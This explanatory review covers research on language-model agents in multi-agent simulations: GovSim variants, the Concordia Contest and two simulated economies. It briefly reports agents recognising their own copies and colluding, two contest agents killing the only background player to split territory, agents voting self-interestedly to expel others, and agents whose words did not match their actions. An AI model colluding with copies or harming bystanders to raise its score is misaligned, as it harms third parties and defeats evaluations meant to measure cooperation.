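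GPT-4.1 could evidently sustain the lake, so hostile groups did not fail because they couldn't do the arithmetic. But the instructions described the lowest rating for liking as "hostility and resentment" and told agents to take it into account, so the agents may just have been acting out the role they were given. Describing relationships as friendly did not reliably raise scores compared with not mentioning relationships at all. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way. In groups of three, telling agents that all their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, so it is risky to treat any wording as a neutral baseline.

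### Coordination without talk

Agents may want to preserve a resource and know how much harvesting it can sustain, but still fail to settle how much each of them should take. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied this problem by removing conversation from GovSim and using identical agents distinguished only by the labels A0 to A4. All agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The conditions differed only in the written steps that the agents followed before choosing a harvest.

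In one condition, agents reasoned about the situation and acted. In another, they predicted what the others would do and chose the best response. Under the new method, each agent first considered whether the situation already assigned everyone a part, and whether the task required agents to act together, divide something up or take turns. Each agent then worked out a division for the whole group and took its own part.

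Groups that simply reasoned and acted scored 26.5% for survival, those that predicted one another scored 32.2%, and those using the new method scored 85.2%. These figures appear to be the share of the 12 months that the fish stock lasted, since a group that used up the stock immediately scored 8.3%, or one-twelfth. If so, the new method made the stock last about ten months on average instead of about three. Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction backfires among identical agents because each expects the others to harvest and so has a reason to harvest first.

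Since the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that coordination matters. It does not fully isolate coordination, because the method gives agents part of the solution by telling them to divide a contested resource into separate shares. When Yuan and colleagues removed the question about roles, survival fell to 58.1%. They explain that agents then divided the pool's full capacity, which is more than the pool can replace. Removing a question about roles therefore led agents to make a mistake about regrowth.

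### Writing laws and voting on them

Besides talking, the communities Ostrom studied made rules and enforced them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave GovSim's agents a way to do the same. An agent can propose a law, such as a catch limit, a fine or a payment from a common treasury, by writing it as a short computer program. The system tests the program on a copy of the game and shows the agents its effects. If a majority votes for the law, the program enforces it in every later round. The simulated town of Emergence World also holds votes, but on a much wider range of matters.

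Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and one without enough savings leaves the game for good. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition.

When the lake could support everyone, 30 of 40 groups with laws succeeded, compared with 21 of 40 without. Rehm presents this as a benefit of self-government, but after correction for the six comparisons he made, chance could produce a gap this large about one time in five. Laws clearly failed in a harsher version, where only one of 40 groups with laws succeeded. In that version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 and its sustainable catch is 28 units, enough for four agents at seven each.

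The agents often proposed the obvious remedy of removing a named member. Such laws made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. Self-interest was part of the reason. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own removal law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3% of the time when the preview named the agent itself. In the harsh version, though, even the agents that a removal law would spare supported it only 18% of the time. Many of these laws also would have removed several members at once, more than the arithmetic required.

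Rehm then took a removal law from one of the runs and changed only when it took effect. The law won 8.3% of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 54.7% when the removal was delayed and the preview named no one. Two-thirds of the agents who saw the delayed version with a one-line summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. Wording had an even larger effect on a separate ballot. Under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% did after one about self-interest. Because votes shifted this much with timing and wording, it makes little sense to describe a model as simply selfish or selfless.

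Each of two changes raised the success rate in the harsh version from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. One gave the agents more time to reason, and all eleven successful groups expelled members. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. Rehm's measure counts starvation as failure but not exile, so the two changes have the same success rate despite these different outcomes.

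### The Energy Society: when thinking costs energy

Agents in GovSim can think and talk without using up any resources. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate survival game in which thinking and talking use energy. The game has no regrowing stock. Five agents, each on a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. An easy job earns 200 energy, a medium one 500 and a hard one 800. When several agents choose the same job, those who solve it split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting until another agent gives it some.

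Everything an agent writes, including its reasoning, has a price:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

A token is a short piece of text, and a model's size is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in billions. Writing 10,000 tokens uses 300 energy for a model of size 4 and 450 for one of size 9. On an easy job, either model would use more energy than it gained, even if it answered correctly.

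Hansen and colleagues ran the game for 30 rounds under two goals. When each agent had to maximise its own energy, no agent donated. The three smaller models survived all 30 rounds, while the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, one small agent used 29% of its actions to donate, almost all donations went to the larger models, and those models stayed active for 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. But the helpers kept reviving agents that used more energy than they earned, and some helpers ran out of energy themselves. Under this shared goal, no agent earned as much energy as it used. Counting donations would record this poorly judged generosity as cooperation.

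Hansen and colleagues also removed the discussion that opened each round. Clashes, in which several agents chose the same job, rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the selfish goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the shared one. They conclude that discussion helps agents coordinate, but much of its apparent benefit may have come from having fewer agents left to compete for jobs. Larger models survived much longer without discussion because they were no longer charged for it, and more active agents means more chances to clash. In another experiment, which kept discussion but removed the extra charge for larger models, all five agents survived and clashes still reached 19.2 and 20.0 per run.

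## The Concordia Contest: cooperating with strangers

In GovSim, agents mostly deal with copies of themselves. The Concordia Contest of 2024 tested how well agents cooperate with co-players they have never met. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, organised it with Google DeepMind and several universities for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

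### Separating the rules from the population

The contest took its method from Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents without language models that learn small video games by trial and error. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call the layout and rules of a game its *substrate* and the other players its *background population*. Together, a substrate and a background population make a *scenario*. Researchers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background population until the test. Since the agents already know the game, a lower score in the test suggests that they have trouble with the new players.

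The method also makes new tests easier to create. Building a new game takes a lot of work, but researchers can make a new test by putting a new population into an existing game. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. A year later, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) had more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why Melting Pot tests agents in different populations. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival brands or will soon fill the roads, and they have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot has a mode for each case. In *resident mode*, the tested agents outnumber the background players, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders who may exploit it. In *visitor mode*, the background players are the majority.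 If drivers in some town always let one car in from each side street, a visiting car has to notice and do the same.

A third mode, *universalization*, fills every place with copies of a single agent, much as GovSim does. One group of agents had learned a game about chemical reactions together. They did well in training and among strangers, but badly when all the players were copies of the same agent, because some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

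Leibo and colleagues also found that training agents to be generous did not reliably prepare them for strangers. The researchers rewarded some agents for the whole group's earnings instead of their own. In two coordination games, these agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, but with strangers they often did little better than agents that moved at random. They had only met cooperators and had no defence against players who exploited them. But in a game about keeping a shared river clean, only the agents trained for the group's benefit did much better than random.

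A 2023 contest based on Melting Pot exposed a problem with the scoring. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams competed in 51 unseen scenarios. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each of the four games instead of training its agents, and included a way to tell its own agents from the background players. In one recorded episode, two submitted agents killed the only background player and then peacefully divided the territory between them. The ranking counted only the earnings of the submitted agents, so teams were not penalised for harming background players. Agapiou and colleagues had already suggested measuring the background players' earnings as well, and Trivedi and colleagues concluded that additional measures of welfare would have discouraged this kind of behaviour.

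### The game master

The 2024 contest replaced the video games with Concordia, an open-source program for simulations that run entirely in written English. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced the program, takes the term *game master* from games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which one player narrates the world and decides what happens when the others try something. In Concordia, a language model has this role. An agent writes what it is trying to do, and the game master decides the outcome, records it as an event and tells the agents what they observe. It also tracks the time and any quantities that have to stay consistent, such as each agent's money.

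For example, an agent playing a factory worker might write, "I promise Rosa that I will strike tomorrow if she does." The game master would record the promise and pass it on to Rosa, who could believe it, bargain over it or tell the boss. StarDojo's agents could not do this because they could only choose from menus. But free text leaves more to the judgement of the game master, a language model that can misread ambiguous sentences. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a later study that used Concordia, the agents chose their actions from multiple-choice lists, which leaves less to interpret but gives agents less freedom.

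Smith and colleagues classify the possible strategies in each situation as cooperative or uncooperative. This makes it possible to score an agent by the share of players who cooperate with one another, without deciding whether one player's gain outweighs another's loss.

The contest measured cooperation less directly, using a component built on a language model to score each agent on what it had gained from the events. Smith and colleagues argue that the score still measures cooperation because they designed the situations to reward agents for finding gains for both sides. Their argument depends on the design of each situation, since an agent's own gains don't always rise with the number of cooperators.

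### Pubs, game shows and villages

Three of the five situations involve no trade or wages. In the first, friends choose a pub for the evening. Each has a favourite but also wants company, and a pub may turn out to be closed. In the second, contestants on a reality show play a series of small games, with time to talk before each decision. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the third, the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance. They also have to win over influential people at home and then contribute what they promised.

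### Haggling over fruit

In the haggling situation, two to four merchants in Fruitville negotiate prices over several rounds. Suppose a seller paid two coins for a box of apples and a buyer can resell it for five. Any price in between leaves both better off. At three coins, the seller gains one and the buyer gains two, and a price of four reverses those gains. A merchant who pushes too hard can lose the deal, in which case neither side gains anything, and may also damage a relationship that would have been worth more than that one sale.

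An exchange from the contest shows why reaching an agreement is not enough. One agent, playing a merchant named Maeve, told a buyer that it had paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offered them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. A sale at the last price would lose three-quarters of a coin per apple, unless the agent was bluffing about what it had paid, in which case the bluff gave the buyer little reason to pay more. A language model that summarised the agent's conduct nevertheless praised its flexibility and the "pragmatic agreement" it reached.

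### The strike

In the labour situation, workers decide each day whether to strike or go to work. A boss can cut wages, and a labour organiser tries to unite the workers. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise pay for everyone, including those who kept working. The workers talk between decisions, so they can make promises, build a reputation or pressure a wavering colleague.

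A simplified version with invented numbers shows the incentives. Five workers have a job that lasts ten days and pays four coins a day. They can strike only on the first day, and strikers earn nothing that day. If at least four strike, the boss pays everyone seven coins a day for the remaining nine days. Otherwise, the wage stays at four. The table shows what one worker earns over the ten days.

| Other workers on strike | Total if this worker strikes | Total if this worker works |
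|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 |
| 4 | 63 | 67 |

A worker gains from striking only if exactly three others strike. If fewer do, the worker loses a day's wage for nothing, and if all four do, the raise comes anyway. If all five leave the strike to the others, each earns 40 coins instead of 63. A worker therefore needs to predict what the others will do and, if possible, persuade them.

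In resident mode, the group might contain four copies of the tested agent and one background player who always works. The four copies can win the raise on their own and earn 63 coins each, but they have to accept that the outsider earns 67. If one copy refuses to strike because this seems unfair, the strike fails. That copy earns 40 coins, and the three strikers earn 36 each.

In visitor mode, one tested agent plays with four background players. If three of them always strike and one never does, the agent's choice decides the outcome, and it should strike. If none of them will ever strike, it should go to work. If all four strike, the two ways of scoring favor different choices. Striking raises the share of cooperators from four-fifths to all, but working earns the agent four more coins. Smith and colleagues write that defecting in the contest's situations typically lowered an agent's own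 score, so this conflict may have been less common in the contest than the example suggests.

### Twenty-five teams and one small model

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams each submitted one agent for the final evaluation. The teams designed only the scaffold. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that Google released in 2024, so teams with more money could not win by using a better model. Agents could call the model only a limited number of times per step. Each team's agent had to handle all five situations, and the program gave it a new life story and personality in each run.

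During development in autumn 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored in public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. These differed from the public ones in time and place, number of players and background population, but came from the same five situations. A team could therefore prepare for haggling in general, but not for the particular merchants its agent would meet.

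Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. On this scale, the average agent scored 0.426. In one scenario the average came close to 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5. The scores measure agents' results, not how often they cooperated. In the simplified strike, where the lowest total is 36 coins and the highest 67, a worker in a fully successful strike earns 63 coins, which gives a score of (63 − 36) / (67 − 36), or about 0.87. Only a worker who doesn't strike while the other four do can score 1. A group whose members all cooperate may therefore be unable to close the whole gap between 0.426 and 1.

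The comparison with a simple baseline is easier to interpret. Only five of the submitted agents did clearly better than the "rational agent", a ready-made agent supplied by the organisers. Most of the others performed about as well or significantly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a page announcing the winners, puts the number of agents that beat the best baseline at 15. The two figures are compatible because the rational agent came 16th in the main ranking, and most of the 15 submissions above it were not far enough ahead to rule out chance.

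### Which skills were missing?

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled the situations with the skills they expected each to require. They then estimated that the labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's score by between 10 and 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising when someone fails to cooperate and responding with a suitable sanction, as workers might do with a colleague who breaks a strike. In a further analysis, skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the rational agent, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

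These estimates are less specific than they look, because there are eight labels and only five situations. In the researchers' list, coordination appears only with the pub and convention following only with the reality show. If every scenario kept the labels of its situation, a low score in the pub could come from poor coordination or from anything else that made the pub difficult. Persuasion applies to every situation except haggling, so the estimate of how much it lowers scores depends heavily on how haggling compares with the other four. Scores from five situations cannot by themselves separate eight effects, so the estimates also depend on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

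In a survey of 20 teams, participants often reported that what an agent said did not match what it did afterwards, which suggests a more basic problem. Such an agent might talk its colleagues into a strike and then go to work, without having planned to deceive them. The others would still lose a day's wage, but the solution would be to make the agent more consistent rather than more honest or persuasive.

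The survey also suggests that the contest rewarded good engineering. Teams that rated their programming skills highly tended to finish near the top, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and final rank (rank 1 being the best). Knowledge of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, had a weak correlation of 0.20 with a worse rank. The exact values mean little because they come from a small group's self-ratings, but a contest between scaffolds inevitably tests how well people can build them.

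### Ranking the agents

Random differences between runs made raw scores hard to compare. One agent might meet a stingy buyer and another a generous one. Smith and colleagues therefore based the main ranking on Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and an unexpected win moves the ratings further. On the usual scale, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that the first agent beats the second:

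chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

In the first round, the top agent had 1588 points and the rational agent 1477, which means the top agent should win about 65% of their comparisons. Even the last agent, with 1412 points, should beat the top one about a quarter of the time. The scores were therefore fairly close, and small changes could reorder much of the ranking.

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. It also puts all agents on a single scale of strength, which works badly if A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. Smith and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking with several methods from voting theory. *Copeland's method* gives an agent a point for each rival it beats in a majority of comparisons. *Ranked pairs* builds an order starting with the clearest majorities and leaves out any result that would create a cycle. An experimental method treats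 every run as a separate election instead of averaging runs first.

The table shows how the six finalists, including the rational agent, ranked among all 26 agents in the first round and against one another in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Run by run | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
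| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

In the final, cgcal, fluffyagent and the loss-aversion agent took the first three places under every method. In the first round, only MegaMind was always in the top three, and cgcal, the eventual winner, placed anywhere from second to thirteenth. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents came out on top under every method, but this holds only for the final.

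MegaMind's results also changed sharply when it played with different agents. In the first round, it beat all 25 rivals in a majority of comparisons, according to its Copeland score. In the final, where the agents played with one another, it lost to three that it had previously beaten and came last by Elo, or fourth by the voting methods. Its designers had given it several "expert" personalities, and it chose the one best suited to counter its opponents. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind. Perhaps countering opponents works well against simple background players but less well against capable agents that are also adapting. One final with six agents cannot establish this, but the reversal shows that a ranking from one population may not hold in another.

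### How strange were the strangers?

The organisers wrote the first background players based on their intuitions about human behaviour. Some were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. An agent that handles these types well may still struggle with people, who can be generous one day and stubborn the next. The best submissions later joined the pool of co-players, which added variety. But the "strangers" in the final all ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and differed only in their scaffolds.

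Two teams tried to avoid the problem of strangers by building agents that looked for allies. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found potential colluders in the group. A similar trick helped the hand-written winner in 2023, but these two agents came only 20th and 23rd by Elo in the first round.

Several participants reported that their agents did much better in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, as can happen when teams adjust a design after every daily score. But the development scenarios used co-players who were open to cooperation, while some of the final scenarios included players who were not. The lower scores could reflect overfitting, less cooperative co-players or both. Testing the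 same agents in new settings with the old co-players, and in the old settings with new co-players, would separate the two effects.

The largest limitation is the model, Gemma 2 9B, which was small even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The average of 0.426 is therefore a poor estimate of what current models can do. The ranking of scaffolds may not carry over either, because a scaffold that helps a weak model keep track of its goals could be useless to a stronger model or even hinder it.

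Researchers can rerun the contest because Smith and colleagues published the scenarios, the submitted agents and the version of Concordia they used. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a later redesign of Concordia for people who evaluate agents, write interactive stories or simulate societies. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a way to set up simulations without writing code. A useful rerun would give the tested agents a newer model but leave the game master and background players unchanged. If all three changed, a higher score might come from better agents, more accommodating background players or a more lenient game master.

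## Two simulated economies: a town in Nepal and AIvilization

The Concordia Contest compared agents with one another. Two studies from 2026 examined whether a whole economy run by agents behaves like a human one. Regmi and colleagues tracked money through their simulated Nepalese town and found that it mostly stayed where it first arrived. Fan and colleagues analysed AIvilization, an online game in which members of the public steer tens of thousands of agents, and concluded that its markets reproduce patterns found in real ones.

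The agents therefore look unlike people in one study and like them in the other. Much of this difference comes from the kind of evidence each study used. Regmi and colleagues changed one condition at a time and measured the response, while Fan and colleagues mostly looked for known patterns in the game's records.

### A town that accounts for every rupee

Regmi and colleagues based their town on Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, and took the positions of its buildings and 762 businesses from map data. Each of the 100 agents has a wallet and a bank account and can see up to 80 metres. Agents can walk around, buy food, work shifts, pay each other, keep notes and invite others to talk. Some own a business and can set its prices and wages. Most runs last two simulated weeks, and every agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B.

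Money can enter or leave the town only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. All other payments are transfers between people and businesses inside the town. If an agent starts the day with 10,000 rupees, earns 600 for a shift, spends 150 on lunch and gives a friend 200, its wallet and bank account must hold a total of 10,250 rupees that evening. A separate program repeated this calculation for every agent from the exported records and found no discrepancy in any of the 91 runs. Regmi and colleagues also compared the town's recorded total with the sum of the agents' balances at 41,328 hourly snapshots, and the two always matched.

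These checks rule out a common problem in simulated economies, where a programming error creates or destroys money and researchers mistake the result for the agents' behaviour. They are not evidence that the agents handle money as people do, since the accounts would also balance if the agents bought things at random.

The small number of runs is a weaker point. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 per condition but ended up with nine, after they switched to running the models on their own machines and chose longer runs instead of more runs. They therefore rely on comparisons within a run or between runs with the same starting state.

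### Twelve times the tourists, the same wages

In the main experiment, tourists arrived at a steady rate for the whole two weeks. The table compares the quietest version of the town with the busiest, which had twelve times as many arrivals.

| Measure | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
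| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | about 1.2 |

Total revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy town as in the quiet one, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and their average revenue was 3.07 times as high (the product differs slightly because of rounding). The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance. Because total revenue was so much higher, wages fell from 90% of revenue in the quiet town to 20% in the busy one.

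Residents' spending contributed little to the rise in revenue. Tourists spent 87,639 rupees in the quiet town and 1,133,633 in the busy one. If all of this counts as business revenue, everyone else spent about 202,000 rupees in the quiet town and 203,000 in the busy one, so nearly all the extra revenue was money that the researchers had sent in with the tourists.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that the money stayed with the businesses. Owners had a tool for changing prices but used it only about 18 times in a typical run. The program did not link wages to how busy a business was, so owners had to think of raising pay unprompted. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners of this option, but did not test it.

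The total wage bill in the table stayed flat, which suggests that the tourist boom created almost no extra paid work. That would be surprising in a real town. A real café owner might not raise wages within two weeks either, but paying for more shifts at the old rate would still have raised the total.

Regmi and colleagues sometimes call the twelvefold difference a shock, although it lasts for the whole run. They also ran an experiment with a temporary shock, in which the number of tourists in town rose about 14-fold for two and a half days and then fell. The figures in the table do not come from that experiment.

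### What happened to a 5,000-rupee grant

The *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of an extra sum of money that someone spends instead of saving. A person who receives 100 rupees and spends 30 more than they otherwise would has a marginal propensity to consume of 30%. Economists use the measure to predict how much a tax rebate or a cash payment will stimulate an economy, because each person's spending becomes someone else's income.

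To measure it in the town, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents at the end of the first day. The other 80 agents served as a comparison group in the same run. This design produces two estimates:

- **From savings:** 311 hours after the grant, the recipients still held 96.7% of the advantage it had given them. The estimated share spent is 100% − 96.7% = 3.3%.
- **From purchases:** after the grant, recipients spent 2,096 rupees each on average and the others spent 1,896. The estimated share spent is (2,096 − 1,896) / 5,000 = 4.0%.

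Neither estimate is reliably different from zero. For human households, Regmi and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 50%.

A French experiment offers a closer comparison because it measured spending week by week. In *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) gave about a thousand people a debit card worth €300 and compared their households' spending with that of about 90,000 others. Households whose card had no restrictions spent about €40 more a week for two weeks, and then no measurable amount more. Over the first month, they spent 23% of the money, while households whose card expired after three weeks spent 61%.

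Boehm and colleagues also report that older American estimates of 50% to 90% over three months fall to about 25% with newer statistical methods, so the lower end of the human range is the better benchmark. The agents still fall short of it, since the variation between the nine runs implies that the savings estimate could be as high as about 16%, but not 23%.

The agents had little reason to spend more, so their saving doesn't show that they were thrifty. Agents without a grant spent about 146 rupees a day. In the ordinary version of the town, the median agent ended the two weeks with about 24,300 rupees, enough to live on for more than five months at that rate. The choice of goods may also have been narrow. The French households put much of their extra spending into clothing and household equipment, while the only purchasing tool that Regmi and colleagues name is for food. A person who had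 enough to eat and could buy only food might also save the grant.

Poorer agents and a wider range of goods would make the test fairer. If agents with worn-out shoes and almost no money still saved 96% of a grant, the comparison with people would be much more informative.

### Two weeks, twelve weeks and twenty-six weeks

Like the rank correlation, other measures of the town's wealth depend on how long a run lasts. A "fifth" in the table is one of five equal groups of agents, ordered from poorest to richest.

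| Length of run | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents that changed fifth | Gini coefficient | Share held by richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80% of agents would move to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, because each would have a one-in-five chance of staying in the same one. Even after 26 weeks, the town was far from that level of movement. There were few long runs, but every 12-week run had a lower rank correlation than every two-week run, so the effect of length is clear.

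The length of a run also affects whether inequality appears to rise or fall. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient rose slightly during the first two weeks, fell to about 0.641 by week ten and then levelled off. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have reported slowly growing inequality and missed the clear fall that followed.

Real people also rarely move far up or down the wealth ranking in two weeks, so the 0.964 is not in itself a sign of strange behaviour. The later decline is weak evidence of a realistic economy, since random gains and losses would gradually scramble any ranking. To judge either figure, researchers would need to compare it with records of real households over the same length of time.

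### Changing the memory and the model

Regmi and colleagues also tested which parts of an agent affect the economy. They first took away the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on notes, which agents otherwise used about 1,369 times a run. None of the economic results changed detectably. Median wealth fell by 4.1% and the Gini coefficient rose by 0.4%, both within the range of chance.

This comparison had only six pairs of runs. With so few, the statistical test can detect an effect only if all six pairs differ in the same direction, so it could easily miss a moderate one. The result might also depend on the task. An agent that works the same shift and eats at the same place every day has little to remember, while one that lends money or negotiates a wage would have much more.

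Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every measured outcome, each in the same direction in all nine pairs of runs. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62.4% more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. The failure rate of economic actions also more than doubled, so some of the new model's agents may have ended up poorer because their tool calls failed, not because they had different attitudes to work or money. A third model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, formatted its tool calls in a way that the server rejected, and its runs stopped almost immediately.

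Social life in the town barely worked with either model. Invitations to talk failed 97.2% of the time with Qwen3.8-27B and 94.8% with gpt-oss-20b, while economic actions succeeded about 96% of the time. Invitations most often failed because of the researchers' limit on how many conversations an agent could be in. In one run, agents were told 3,894 times that they were already in too many conversations.

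Regmi and colleagues rightly treat the limit as their own design choice, not as evidence of poor social skills, but they find it notable that the agents kept trying. The agents had few alternatives, though, because 97.7% of attempts to leave a conversation failed, as did all 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation. Even an agent that understood the message and tried to free up a place would usually have failed.

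The faulty conversation tools may also have affected the economic results. In a real town, workers ask for raises, threaten to leave and tell each other who pays best. If agents can rarely start a conversation, owners face little of this pressure, so flat wages are less surprising.

### How AIvilization works

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) launched AIvilization in August 2025 and announced a six-week experiment with 100,000 agents. Players choose a personality type for their agent and can then guide it by setting a long-term goal, giving a short command such as buying a fish, or chatting with it. The rest of the time, the agent acts on its own, under the same rules as everyone else.

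Those rules make it hard for agents to survive. An agent in the most basic home has at most 80 points of energy, and an hour of paid work uses 20, so it can work for four hours before it has to stop. Sleep restores ten points an hour, so a full recovery takes eight hours. In the best home, the limit is 400 points and sleep restores 50 an hour, so an agent can work for 20 hours before it needs the same eight hours of sleep. Agents also have to eat and look after their health.

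Production follows fixed recipes, and an agent missing one ingredient can't substitute another. A computer chip needs a transistor and a circuit board. The transistor needs a copper ingot and an iron ingot, and the circuit board needs another copper ingot and pure silicon. The ingots and silicon in turn need wood, ores and coal. The recipes add up to 17 items, including the chip, for an agent that makes everything itself, and making them uses 616 energy and almost 31 game hours. Buying some parts from others saves much of that effort, which gives agents a reason to specialise and trade.

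Schooling takes time away from work but leads to better jobs. An hour of lessons costs 200 coins, uses 20 energy and raises an agent's education score by one point. The base wage is 250 coins an hour for a cleaner and 1,411 for a chief executive. To apply for the chief executive job, an agent must have an education score of at least 604, rank in roughly the top 6.5% of the population by education, and have a good enough home and a circuit board. A language model acting as mayor then chooses among the applicants. Because eligibility depends partly on rank, an agent can lose it when others study more.

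### The price of ten fish

Agents buy from and sell to an automatic pool, not each other. Each good has a pool with a stock of that good and a stock of coins, and the game keeps the product of the two constant:

goods × coins = k

The current price is the number of coins divided by the number of goods. An agent that buys *b* units pays whatever keeps the product at *k*:

cost = k / (goods − b) − coins

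Suppose a pool holds 100 fish and 10,000 coins. Then *k* is 1,000,000 and the price is 100 coins per fish. Ten fish cost 1,000,000 / 90 − 10,000 = 1,111 coins, or about 111 each. The pool now has 90 fish and 11,111 coins, so the price rises to about 123. If another agent then sells ten fish to the pool, that agent receives 1,111 coins and the price returns to 100.

In Pokhara, prices change only when an owner decides to change them, while in AIvilization every purchase automatically raises the price and every sale lowers it. Wages differ in the same way. AIvilization multiplies the base wage by an index of average prices, so pay rises with prices without any employer deciding to raise it. The difference between Pokhara's rigid economy and AIvilization's responsive one therefore comes partly from their rules, and would probably remain if the studies exchanged agents.

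Money also works differently in the two simulations. AIvilization creates coins when agents sell to a pool and withdraws coins when they buy from it. This lets the money supply grow with production, but it also prevents researchers from tracing a fixed sum through the economy as they can in Pokhara.

### Patterns in the markets and in wealth

Fan and colleagues examined 555,402 five-minute price records for 23 goods. They looked for several patterns that economists know from financial markets:

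- **Heavy tails:** extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict. The usual measure, excess kurtosis, is 0 for a bell curve and had a median of 137 across the goods.
- **Volatility clustering:** large price changes tend to follow large ones, and small changes follow small ones. The correlation between the sizes of successive changes had a median of 0.186.
- **Volume and volatility:** prices move more when agents trade more. This correlation had a median of 0.436.

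All 23 goods had positive values on all three measures. Fan and colleagues also describe the markets as stable, citing a week when the price of fish stayed between 304.4 and 304.8 coins. But fish was unusually stable. Over the whole period, the price of apples rose 184-fold, the price of industrial goods rose about tenfold and the price of wood fell by half.

These changes show that trading moved prices away from the designers' original list, but not that agents traded sensibly. Any agent can grow an apple in six game minutes without materials. In a human market, a 184-fold price rise would normally attract many new growers, whose sales would push the price back down. Unless the designers set the first price far too low, the apple market looks less like a human market than the general patterns suggest.

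Fan and colleagues also compared education and wealth among 11,856 employed agents. The rank correlation between the two was 0.648, and each extra point of education was associated with about 0.45% more wealth. Median wealth was 26,000 coins for cleaners and 7.97 million for chief executives.

The rules account for much of this link, because they reserve the best-paid jobs for the most educated agents. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the link, but argue that the population sorted itself into lasting groups without being designed to. The sorting could also have happened because wealthy agents can afford more lessons, or because agents that joined early have had longer to collect both education and money. Fan and colleagues' statistical model has no variable for time in the game, so it cannot separate these effects.

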